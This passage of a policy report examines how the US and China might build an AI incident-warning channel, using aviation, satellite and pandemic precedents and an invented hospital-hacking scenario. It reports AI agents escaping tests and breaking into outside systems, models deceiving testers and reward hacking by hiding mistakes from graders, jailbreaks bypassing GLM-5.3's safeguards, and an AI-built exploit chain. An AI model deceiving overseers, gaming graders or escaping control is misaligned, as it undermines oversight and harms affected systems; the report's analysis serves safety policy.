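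The crash of China Eastern flight 5735 tested those rules. On 21 March 2022, a Boeing 737 dived into a mountain in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. US–China relations were poor, but American investigators took part in the investigation, with advisers from Boeing and the engine maker. When Chinese engineers could not read the damaged cockpit voice recorder properly, the two countries worked on the recorders together in Beijing and Washington. According to Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, the Americans rebuilt a broken connector and recovered all four audio channels. They gave the audio to China and kept no copy, but they kept their files on the flight data so that they could help with the final report.

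China should have published that report within about a year, but apparently still has not. In 2023 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) called the accident "very complicated and extremely rare". In 2024 it said it had found nothing wrong with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather. When a Chinese citizen asked for a progress report in May 2025, the CAAC refused, citing "national security and social stability".

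More information eventually came out because American law requires the NTSB to release its records on a foreign crash after two years, or sooner if the final report comes first. In March 2024, as the two-year mark approached, the NTSB's Sathya Silva warned the CAAC that the NTSB might soon have to give flight data to anyone who asked, and said that investigators would prefer China to publish it in a final report. In January 2026 a Chinese citizen asked for the records. The NTSB sent them on 29 April and published the recorder report two days later.

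According to the report, the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position at 29,000 feet, and the engines then slowed down. A pilot has to lift these switches before moving them, so an accidental knock is unlikely. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told the Associated Press that the control movements had "the earmarks of a struggle in the cockpit", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. In *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, Regan quotes another expert who cautioned that the data do not prove who moved the switches or why. Only China has the cockpit audio, which might settle those questions.

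The system worked where aircraft safety was concerned. Any fault in the 737 could also have been present in thousands of others in service around the world. American investigators had the flight data within months, and the NTSB's analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash, according to Chen and Broderick in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash*. The information China withheld was probably about a person. Airlines elsewhere could have used it to review how they look after pilots' mental health, but it didn't affect whether their planes were safe to fly.

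The release may make the next investigation harder. China sent the recorder to Washington under international rules that were supposed to keep its contents confidential, and four years later they were on the internet. US law required the NTSB to release them, and the agency had warned Beijing, but a Chinese official deciding whether to send another recorder will remember what happened. An American agency holding a confidential Chinese report on an AI failure could face the same conflict, unless the report was classified or exempt from disclosure by law.

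### Satellites

Satellites offer a more recent and more encouraging example. A collision in orbit can destroy both spacecraft and scatter debris that threatens others. For years, when NASA expected one of its satellites to pass dangerously close to a Chinese one, it sent China a note asking the Chinese operator to hold its course while NASA moved. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, said that China's space agency had just done the same for the first time. It warned NASA of a possible collision, recommended that the American satellite hold its course and offered to move its own.

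Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress authorises it or NASA obtains a certification that includes an FBI review. Collision notices still got through because they are so limited. In 2021 NASA also exchanged information with China about their spacecraft orbiting Mars, and described this as customary practice for avoiding collisions. Rivals can evidently keep exchanging narrow safety messages under a broad ban on cooperation, provided that officials on both sides agree on their purpose.

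One notice did not make such warnings routine, though. In December 2025, a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch passed about 200 metres from one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. SpaceX said that, as far as it knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators already in orbit. The two space agencies had a way to contact each other, but many satellites now belong to companies, as do most frontier AI models.

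### Which conditions does AI share?

These cases differ in who suffers from the accident, whether the other side would find out anyway, what a report gives away and who has to send it. Two kinds of AI event from 2026 stand at the bottom for comparison:

| Event | Who bears the harm | Can the other side detect it? | What a report reveals | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor accident | The country itself and its neighbours | Yes, once radiation crosses the border | Little of military use | Nuclear authorities and the IAEA |
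| Nuclear weapon accident | Both sides, if one mistakes it for an attack | An explosion, yes; its cause, no | Weaknesses in control of the weapons | Leaders and armed forces |
| Close call at sea | Both crews | Yes, both are present | Very little | Naval officers |
| Airliner crash | Passengers, and users of the same aircraft | The crash, yes; its cause, rarely | Little about technology, but it may embarrass | Accident investigators |
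| Possible satellite collision | Both operators and others in nearby orbits | Usually, by tracking | A planned change of course | Space agencies and companies |
| Escaped AI agent | Owners of the systems it enters, in any country | Often the break-in, but not whose agent it is | Ways into the systems, and the agent's hacking ability | Developers, then governments |
| AI fault found in a test | Users of any model with the same fault | Rarely, unless the model is open-weight | Possibly a dangerous technique, or the developer's progress | Developers |

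An escaped agent most resembles the cases in which sharing has worked. It can cross a border as easily as a radioactive cloud, its victims may find traces of it, and its owner has good reason to explain what happened before the victims call it an attack. If an American agent entered servers in Shenzhen, Washington would face roughly the choice Moscow faced after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, between reporting the accident and waiting for another country to detect it. But the traces might take longer to interpret. Swedish scientists took less than an hour to work out from a filter that a reactor had failed, whereas Hugging Face did not know whose agent had broken in when it announced the intrusion.

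Getting rivals to share faults found in tests is much harder. If a Chinese laboratory finds that its agents deceive their testers, no instrument in California will detect it. The laboratory loses nothing directly by staying silent, and a report might help a competitor. Aviation overcomes this partly because Chinese and American airlines fly the same aircraft, so Boeing needs to know why one crashed in China. The link is weaker in AI. American companies that build products on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models would want to know about a fault in Qwen, just as Chinese airlines want to know about a fault in the 737. Claude and GPT create no such common interest because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer them in China.

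The rules for when to send a warning also suit AI less well than the nuclear rules suit reactors. Gomez and colleagues point out that EU law and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm, which a developer may never see because it happens on somebody else's systems. They argue for earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the danger and its results. The 1986 nuclear convention already works that way, since a "likely" release is enough to trigger a warning. But a reactor operator can use pressure and temperature readings to estimate what will escape, whereas an AI developer whose model has deceived it once has no comparable way to estimate what the model will do next.

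Naval officers, crash investigators and satellite controllers mostly dealt with people who did the same job on the other side, and their messages were narrow enough that both sides knew what to include. The economic officials who negotiated the AI channel would first have to ask an engineer whether a message was urgent.

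## What could a withheld warning cost?

Nobody has measured the harm caused by a late warning about an AI system. Epidemiologists have estimated it for infectious disease, where cases multiply while officials wait. Governments have tried to set a legal deadline for outbreak warnings.

### SARS and the 24-hour rule

The first known patient with SARS, a severe lung disease that went on to kill 774 people, fell ill in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong on 16 November 2002. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak 87 days later, on 11 February 2003. Some of the delay arose because doctors needed weeks to realise that scattered cases of pneumonia were connected. Secrecy also contributed. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, investigators sent the province a report marked "top secret" in late January, and nobody with permission to open it was available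 for three days. Ten days after China's notice, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Canada, Singapore and Vietnam.

China had not broken the international health rules of the time, which covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO members replaced those rules with the International Health Regulations of 2005. A government now has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent health event. It must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The regulations carry no penalties, and officials can delay the notification deadline by delaying the assessment.

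### Wuhan

The outbreak of COVID-19 tested the new rules:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority announces 27 cases of pneumonia |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | China replies, reporting 44 cases |
| 12 January | China publishes the virus's genetic sequence |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
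| 23 January | Wuhan locks down |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| 12 March | German states begin to close schools |

Accounts differ on how the WHO first learned of the COVID-19 outbreak. Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Proactive Social Distancing on COVID-19 Outbreaks in 58 Cities, China*, write that the WHO's regional office received a report on 31 December 2019. According to the WHO's timeline, its China office found the announcement on the Wuhan authority's website. Either way, the world knew about the cluster early, and the more harmful delays were in information about what the disease was and how it spread.

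A team in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* dates the official publication of the sequence a week later. A colleague of the team posted the sequence on 11 January, and the authorities closed the Shanghai laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The Associated Press later reported that China's top health official had privately warned provincial officials of a grave threat on 14 January, six days before the public learned that the virus was spreading between people.

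### Estimates of what delay cost

The best-known estimate comes from Lai and colleagues' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Nature, 2020). They simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities, using mobile phone location data to estimate how people moved between cities and how much contact they had. They then reran the simulation with the same measures (finding and isolating patients, restricting travel and reducing contact) starting on different dates.

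With measures starting on their real dates, the model produced about 114,000 cases in mainland China by 29 February 2020. Acting one week earlier would have cut that by 66%, two weeks earlier by 86%, and three weeks earlier by 95%, leaving about 6,000 cases. The review *China's Fight Against COVID-19* cites the same model's estimate that there would have been 67 times as many cases without any measures.

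Other methods also suggest that short delays were harmful. The same review cites a study in which another five days' delay would have tripled the size of the epidemic, which implies that it was doubling about every three days. Du and colleagues compared real cities instead of simulated dates and found that each day's delay in social distancing put off containment by 2.41 days (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 3.86). At the central estimate, a city that started a week late needed about 17 more days to contain its outbreak.

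The simulation by Lai and colleagues has an important limit as a guide to withheld warnings because it models an earlier response rather than an earlier warning. On 2 January, three weeks before the Wuhan lockdown, officials knew of a few dozen patients, and no government would have shut a city of 11 million people on that evidence. The model also counts cases only inside China, so it doesn't estimate what other countries lost by learning late.

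Many of those countries were slow to act even after they were warned. Germany's stricter nationwide measures began on 12 March, six weeks after the WHO declared an emergency, according to *Policy disparities in response to the first wave of COVID-19*. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for the WHO called February 2020 a "lost month". The Associated Press reported that China's silence about transmission lasted six days, so the slow response probably did Germany more harm than the late notice.

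The United States has since left the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19, and it took effect a year later. His administration also rejected amendments to the health regulations. American officials can still read what the WHO publishes, but in the next outbreak they will probably depend more on allies and on direct contact with Beijing.

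### How much warning time does the American lead give?

If an AI fault appears only in very capable models, the leading developer encounters it first, and the others encounter it in their own models when they catch up. Until then, a warning could reach them early.

The newest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how long ago proprietary models first reached the scores that open-weight models reach now. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI had found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14. For hacking alone, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down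 from six to ten in 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3% of performance, which can't be converted into warning time without knowing how fast scores are rising.

Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's present one, but the time a warning gives depends on how long the follower will take to match the leader's present model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both gaps. The July estimates were that Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched the American frontier of about five months earlier, but that Moonshot and Z.ai would each need almost nine months from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to match it. The second gap is longer when the leader has just made a large jump, which is also when new kinds of dangerous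 behaviour seem most likely to appear.

Developers also test models before anyone outside can use them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. If a tester finds a fault on the first day of such a period, a rival 93 days behind the public version would reach a similar model about 135 days later.

Slow disclosure can use up most of that time. OpenAI published the full account of its agents' first unintended internet access 92 days after the event. A Chinese developer 93 days behind could have read it only one day before reaching the same point. The comparison is rough because some of the models the agents ran on were not public, and because the fault lay partly in the test's network and could have been present in a much weaker system.

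### A fault in a training method that everyone copies

Developers now train many models by giving them tasks and letting software, often another model, grade the results. The trained model may learn to fool the grader instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An American laboratory might discover that a common type of grader teaches models to hide their mistakes, and that the usual tests don't detect this behavior.

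A Chinese laboratory that received this warning could give its graders answers it knows are bad, see which ones pass, and check its finished models for hidden mistakes. Acting on the warning would take little work before a training run and a lot after one, and it would be too late to fix any copies of the weights already released.

So the warning loses value in steps. Withholding it for a month may do no harm if the rival starts no training run that month, but could do a great deal if the rival releases a model. If the fault appears only in models more capable than the rival's, the warning could stay useful for three to nine months on the estimates above. If the rival already uses the same grader, it already has the problem, and the American lead gives it no extra time.

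The rival may also not need the warning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai studied reward hacking while training GLM-5.3. The company accepted a grader only if it passed a correct solution and rejected untouched or unfinished work. That check would catch a crude fault, but probably not a model that produces a finished answer with a well-hidden mistake.

### A capable model in criminal hands

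GLM-5.3 is the best recent example of a powerful hacking model becoming available to anyone. When Z.ai announced it in August 2026, only selected security partners could use it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights because of the risk, then released them.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks by itself, and so treat its release as the end of the roughly five-month head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks the model lower, at a level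 that closed models had reached by early 2026. Even so, Chinese models are clearly becoming more capable of cyberattacks. Earlier, in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, then a leading Chinese model, could not take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20.

Governments don't need to be warned that an open-weight model exists, because its release is public, but a warning about what criminals are doing with it can be very useful for a short time. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model turned them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page.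 *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian summary, adds that the attack worked on six successive releases and took 12 to 48 hours to build each time. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 was spent. A government that heard of such an attack within hours could tell banks and hospitals to switch browsers or update at once, but a warning two days later might come after their computers had already been attacked.

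Theft is different, because only the victim and the thief may know about it. If criminals stole the weights of an unreleased American model, Beijing could use a warning to alert its banks, ask its data centres to watch for the model, and look for the thieves. The warning would stay useful until open-weight models caught up, perhaps in four to nine months, after which the stolen copy would give criminals little they could not download. If Chinese intelligence had taken the weights, however, a warning would mainly reveal that the Americans had noticed the theft.

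### An attack that spreads by itself

Malicious programs called worms copy themselves from one machine to the next. An AI agent could in principle do the same while looking for new ways to break in, and it would then spread much like an epidemic. If the number of infected systems doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> in *t* days. With a doubling time of three days, the number would double four times during 12 days without a warning, so 1,000 infected systems would become 16,000.

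The result depends heavily on the speed:

| Doubling time | After 1 day | After 6 days | After 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4 times | 4,096 times | 16.8 million times |
| 3 days | 1.3 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 7 days | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

These factors are upper limits, because a worm slows down as it runs out of machines to infect. If only 20,000 systems had the weakness and 1,000 were already infected, the standard formula for limited growth with a three-day doubling time gives about 9,100 infected systems after 12 days, instead of 16,000.

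The rival would use the warning to block the worm's connections, shut off the service it enters through, and isolate infected machines. If infections double every three days, they grow little during a 24-hour wait for a reply. If they double every 12 hours, they quadruple in that time. Some worms have spread too fast for any message to help. The Slammer worm of January 2003 at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In slower outbreaks, one small fact can be enough to contain the worm. WannaCry, the ransomware of 2017, checked a certain web address before it ran, and a British researcher largely stopped it within hours by registering that address.

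Withholding a warning about a worm is also more likely to hurt the country that withholds it. If a worm infects 16 times as many machines in China, it can attack American networks from 16 times as many machines there, whereas a badly trained Chinese model may harm only its own users.

### When silence costs little

A warning prevents harm only if the rival would have missed the fault, takes the warning seriously, and can act on it. If these conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, the warning prevents one-eighth of the expected harm. Even that may be too high, because a laboratory with the staff to fix a subtle training fault is also the most likely to find it unaided, and one that would miss it may not be able to fix it.

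All three failures have happened in some form. A second laboratory reportedly found the undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses within about a month of the first. European governments lost weeks after an official alarm in 2020. The means to respond can also run short. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency security teams were overstretched in October 2026, during a wave of serious software flaws. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, but an overstretched team would have to postpone another repair to handle one more warning.

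For AI, researchers have measured the lag between models and how quickly an open-weight model can turn a repair into an attack. There appears to be no public record of an AI agent spreading by itself through many organisations, so the doubling times above come from epidemics and older computer worms. No one has estimated how much harm an earlier warning between AI developers would have prevented.

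The nearest thing to a real case involves two American companies. One OpenAI team saw the first warning signs about eight weeks before the OpenAI notice that prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. If OpenAI had understood and published those signs in late May, Anthropic might have started its search in early June. The organisation that Anthropic's model had broken into in April might then have learned of the break-in earlier, instead of in late July.

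## How would a working AI incident channel be built?

The September 2026 agreement did not name staff for the incident channel, set a threshold for using it or include a form for messages. The most detailed published plan covering these points comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Elmgren and Koh wrote it as a preview of a longer study, between the Beijing summit in May and the September agreement.

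They would limit the channel to two governments, which would send warnings voluntarily and make no binding promises. The messages would contain technical facts about an incident, with no intelligence, accusations or arguments about AI policy. Civilian agencies would run the channel, because political quarrels may disrupt military contacts more easily. Officials would also use it regularly for minor matters, so that they already know each other when something serious happens. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University saw a similar advantage in the American proposal of September, telling Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that it requires the two countries to recognise shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first.

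Elmgren and Koh define an incident narrowly, as an AI system's failure, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour that endangers life or property in a way that needs "an urgent large-scale response". Unlike the OECD's definition, theirs doesn't require actual harm, so the theft of a frontier model's weights by criminals could count before anyone had used them. But it leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and probably most of the test break-ins of 2026, which were over before anyone needed a large-scale response.

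The plan has three tiers that govern when and how officials use the channel. It builds on a distinction the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. Incident response means containing the damage. Officials need to know which of these a message concerns, because only some messages justify waking a minister at night.

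A later IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, places notification inside a larger standing dialogue. The two governments would also agree on definitions, exchange routine information and review incidents together afterwards. The proposal adapts the structure of the 1998 US–China maritime safety agreement, with a coordinating group and several subgroups that would include technical officials, companies, and military and civilian cybersecurity specialists. The reviews are a useful addition, since American and Soviet naval officers learned a lot from theirs. But China has suspended the maritime talks before, and a larger dialogue has more meetings that a government could cancel in protest.

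### Who would answer?

For now the channel is only an open line between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff, according to Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from CAISI, and the Foreign Ministry run the Chinese end with the CAC. The State Department already hosts the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link. An AI centre could copy that arrangement, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

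The difficulty is that few agencies have both technical skill and political authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds this gap in both governments, and Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes the Chinese side in more detail. The main candidates compare as follows:

| Agency | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | Experience with crisis links | Little capacity to test models |
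| CAISI | Testing agreements with the leading laboratories | Cannot order a laboratory to do anything |
| US Treasury | Bessent's access to the president | Small staff, little history in AI |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Experience of international AI talks | Cannot direct the agencies that manage AI |
| CAC | Regulates and tests models, close to the leadership | Little experience with foreign officials |
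| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency | Coordinates AI policy, strong ties to He Lifeng | Not mainly a technical agency |

CAISI would be an essential but fragile host for the channel. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its model evaluations. Its agreements with laboratories are voluntary, so a company could refuse an urgent request to explain an incident. CAISI would also need help with some warnings from the Energy Department, which has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since 2024.

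China has no close equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions, several of which test models, but the network itself does not. The CAC is the best candidate for a technical contact. It serves as the office of a Communist Party commission led by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, so an alarm could reach top leaders quickly. Sheehan suggests that the NDRC lead the Chinese delegation and that the CAC perhaps lead a working group on testing. That makes sense for talks, but an urgent message should go straight to people who understand models.

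The CAC also oversees CNCERT, which has publicly accused American intelligence of hacking, so American officials would want a promise that nobody will use an incident message in any future accusation. Chinese officials would want the same promise about the NSA, which has a leading role in the American government's classified testing of models.

### When to call

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Gomez and colleagues offer the most developed set of criteria for AI. Officials would ask eight questions in order and reach one of three decisions: "escalate" when countries need to coordinate, "alert" when they should share information or offer help, and "discard" when no international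 response is needed.

| Question | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the event? | If not, discard |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude it, as many do for military AI? | If so, discard |
| 3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? | If so, escalate at once, even without harm |
| 4. Does it share a cause with other recent events? | If so, judge them together |
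| 5. What harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")? | Severe harm that also crosses borders means escalate |
| 6. Does containing it require other countries? | Without severe harm, this can still mean alert |
| 7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts as a separate reason for concern |
| 8. Did a near miss reveal a fault that others may share? | If so, alert |

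The fourth question deals with small events that add up. When people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, it produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak. A single image might rank as level 2 or 3, but together they counted as severe. The eighth question led to an alert about a badly secured database at Moltbook. Researchers took 1.5 million login tokens from it in under three minutes, and although little harm followed, criminals could have done the same.

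The researchers tried the criteria on ten real or alleged incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. This test measures whether the criteria would catch events that people already consider important, and other assessors might grade those events differently. The severity scale also needs work. The researchers escalated the Grok images as severe, but even taken together, the images did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions.

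A usable channel would need numerical thresholds that a duty officer can check. Gomez and colleagues point to EU rules for computer failures at financial firms, which use measures such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two affected member states. Those rules also require firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. Counting events doesn't work for continuous harm. For example, roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The researchers would watch for abnormal changes in the rate of such cases, which a routine meeting could deal with better than an emergency line.

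The two plans differ on state hacking. Under the eight questions, the suspected Chinese state campaign that used Claude Code would be escalated immediately, whereas Elmgren and Koh would keep such attacks out of the channel. Gomez and colleagues deliberately leave out intent because officials can rarely establish it at the start. Leaving it out is the better rule for a first message, because a government that tries to rule out a state attack before sending one may delay it for weeks.

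### The first 48 hours of an invented incident

Suppose a criminal gang builds a hacking agent on a Chinese open-weight model. The agent runs on rented servers and enters hospitals through an unpatched flaw in software that stores medical images. By 8 am on a winter Friday in Ohio (9 pm in Beijing), it has reached eight hospitals in the United States, Britain, Brazil and China. The number doubles every 12 hours until hospitals learn how to protect themselves.

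| Hour (Beijing time) | Hospitals | What Washington knows | What Beijing knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday, 9 pm) | 8 | Nothing; staff in Ohio think a server has crashed | Nothing |
| 4 (Saturday, 1 am) | 10 | A security contractor tells CISA that the intruder looks like an AI agent | Nothing |
| 8 (5 am) | 13 | Britain reports two more cases | A Guangzhou hospital reports an outage |
| 12 (9 am) | 16 | CAISI suspects a Chinese open-weight model, but nobody knows who runs the agent | Washington's first message links Guangzhou to the foreign cases |
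| 18 (3 pm) | 23 | Beijing replies that three Chinese hospitals are affected and one control server is in Shenzhen | The developer thinks the model is its own |
| 24 (9 pm) | 32 | Both governments publish the same advice | The same |
| 48 (Sunday, 9 pm) | 40 | The software's maker has released a repair | The same, plus what police found on the Shenzhen server |

At hour 12, American officials have to decide whether to call. The incident already fits the IAPS definition because it endangers patients and needs a large response. Under the eight questions, it might count only as an alert, since hospitals have postponed operations but nobody has died. If the channel carried alerts, officials would send the message anyway. If it carried only escalations, and the first patient died at hour 24, every later step would be delayed by 12 hours, and the advice would appear when 64 hospitals were affected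 instead of 32.

The first message could be short:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| What happened | An automated intruder is disabling scan storage at American and British hospitals |
| Confidence | High that it is an AI agent, medium on which model, none on who runs it |
| Signs to look for | The addresses of two control servers and the name of a file it leaves behind |
| What to do | Disconnect the named storage software from the internet |
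| Questions | Are Chinese hospitals affected? Can the developer recognise the agent's commands? |
| Next update | At hour 18, or sooner if a patient is harmed |

The message leaves out patients' data, how the agent gets in, and any suggestion of blame. Elmgren and Koh would base a standard form on existing work, including the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database, so that nobody has to invent one during a crisis.

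Much could go wrong before hour 12. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection, fragmented responsibility and response capacity that "exists on paper only" among the main weaknesses in handling AI incidents. The Ohio hospital might restart its server several times before calling anyone. The model's developer can't help at this stage because it has no logs to check. CAISI might name the wrong model, which is why the message includes a confidence level.

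The process could next break down on Saturday morning in Beijing, where a duty officer at the Foreign Ministry may not understand the message and senior officials may be slow to gather at a weekend, as they were after the spy plane collision of 2001. Sending a copy directly to the CAC would help, because it may already have the Guangzhou report. When Beijing replies, sending the hospital's full logs might require a data export review, but sending the address of one server probably would not.

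By hour 24, neither government has told Brazil anything, although the agent was in one of its hospitals from the start. Washington tells Britain through their usual contacts, but Brazil has to wait for the public advice.

At about hour 30, an American security company might notice that the model is Chinese and the server is in Shenzhen, and publicly blame Beijing. Neither fact shows who sent the agent. Washington could use the channel to say that it has not attributed the incident to Beijing. Ideally, the two governments would already have agreed that a model's country of origin is not evidence of who is using it.

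Qiao and colleagues propose five kinds of coordination that would make such a response easier: comparable safety tests, checks on whether developers keep their commitments, joint incident reporting and response, arrangements for agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity. Comparable tests could help CAISI and a Chinese laboratory agree on which model the agent used. They also say each party should be responsible for what it controls. In the hospital case, the developer cannot recall its model, but the companies that rent out the servers can shut them down, and the software's maker can fix the flaw.

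### Two governments or more?

Elmgren and Koh prefer a bilateral channel, which others could join later, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and two parties are easier to coordinate than twenty. Yang objects that a hotline between two capitals suits AI much less well than it suits nuclear weapons, which a handful of states keep in known places. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. They handled about two-thirds of the traffic from what the company calls the Global South. A failure in one of those models might therefore appear first in Brazil or Kenya.

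The hospital case supports both arguments. A conference of twenty governments would be unlikely to have agreed on a message by hour 12, but the bilateral channel left Brazil uninformed. The two governments could easily fix this by agreeing in advance that either may pass protective advice to any affected country without asking the other.

Alternatively, a neutral country with ties to both sides, such as Singapore, could host the channel. It could remove companies' names from reports, as NASA does with pilots' reports, and warn other countries. It could also keep receiving messages when Washington and Beijing were not speaking. But a host would add a step to every urgent message and would learn both sides' weaknesses, so it would become a target for spies. A government that wants to acknowledge an AI agent as its own would also need to do so directly. The idea therefore fits anonymous near-miss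 reports better than emergencies. There appears to be no detailed public proposal for such a host.

### Could laboratories talk to each other directly?

Laboratories know the most about their own models and could warn each other within minutes. Lim and Kok write that the September proposal leaves out a key element, private companies. Asia Society writes that the real expertise is in small teams at the leading developers, and that any agreement needs a way to include them.

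A laboratory can't tell a foreign government that the laboratory's own government did not order an attack, and it competes with the laboratory at the other end of the channel. Officials can also order some protective measures that a laboratory can only recommend, such as closing a dangerous connection to a power station. MacCarthy and Schonander would rely on frequent contact between technical specialists in government agencies, and would treat that contact as an exchange of information rather than a negotiation.

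The IAPS plan uses CAISI as the link between the channel and American laboratories. A direct technical line could be added once the governments have opened a case. In the hospital incident, CAISI's engineers could question the Chinese developer about the agent's commands while a CAC official listened. Beijing suspects that American laboratories are becoming part of the national security state, so an American company that wrote to the developer on its own might look like a front for an intelligence agency.

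### Emergencies only, or near misses too?

Near-miss reports would keep the channel in use during months without incidents. Under the eight questions, a near miss deserves an alert if it reveals a fault that other systems may share. Some Chinese scholars also want more than an emergency line. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has called for reciprocal exchange on safety-incident reporting and model-testing methods, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*.

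The volume of reports could be a problem, because an official who received one for every unsanctioned action in every laboratory's tests would soon stop reading them. Near misses also come mainly from inside laboratories, and reporting one may reveal a model's new ability. American developers publish more of their failures than Chinese ones do, so Washington might feel it was giving more than it received.

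The IAPS plan allows a compromise because it combines an emergency line with regular non-emergency exchanges. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, likewise considers voluntary reporting channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Near misses could go into a monthly bulletin with the model's name removed, but only if the same fault might exist on the other side. A near miss should move to the emergency line if the danger continues. For example, if an engineer cancels an agent's command to close a town's water valves, the report can wait for the bulletin unless the same agent is still running pumps in other cities.

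### What if Beijing suspends the channel?

American officials worry that Beijing would demand concessions for joining, as it has with earlier arrangements, or later suspend the channel to get them. Elmgren and Koh think the strongest safeguard is for both governments to see roughly equal risks, since neither would then want to obstruct a channel that protects it. They see signs of this in Washington's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview and in Xi's warnings about "technological loss of control".

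The governments can hope for that condition but cannot write it into an agreement. American and Chinese sailors shared a risk of collision in 2022, yet Beijing still stopped the maritime talks. Other features of the plan may help more. A voluntary channel that carries only facts offers little to bargain over, and its civilian hosts may attract less attention in a quarrel over Taiwan. The proposed renewal provisions could make the channel more vulnerable, because each renewal is a chance to ask for concessions. The governments could avoid this by making renewal automatic unless one of them withdraws.

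Washington could also keep sending warnings to a line that nobody answered. If Beijing, angry at the security company's accusation, suspended the channel at hour 30 of the hospital incident, Chinese hospitals would still have the published advice. The Americans would lose the contents of the server in Shenzhen, which only Chinese police could provide.
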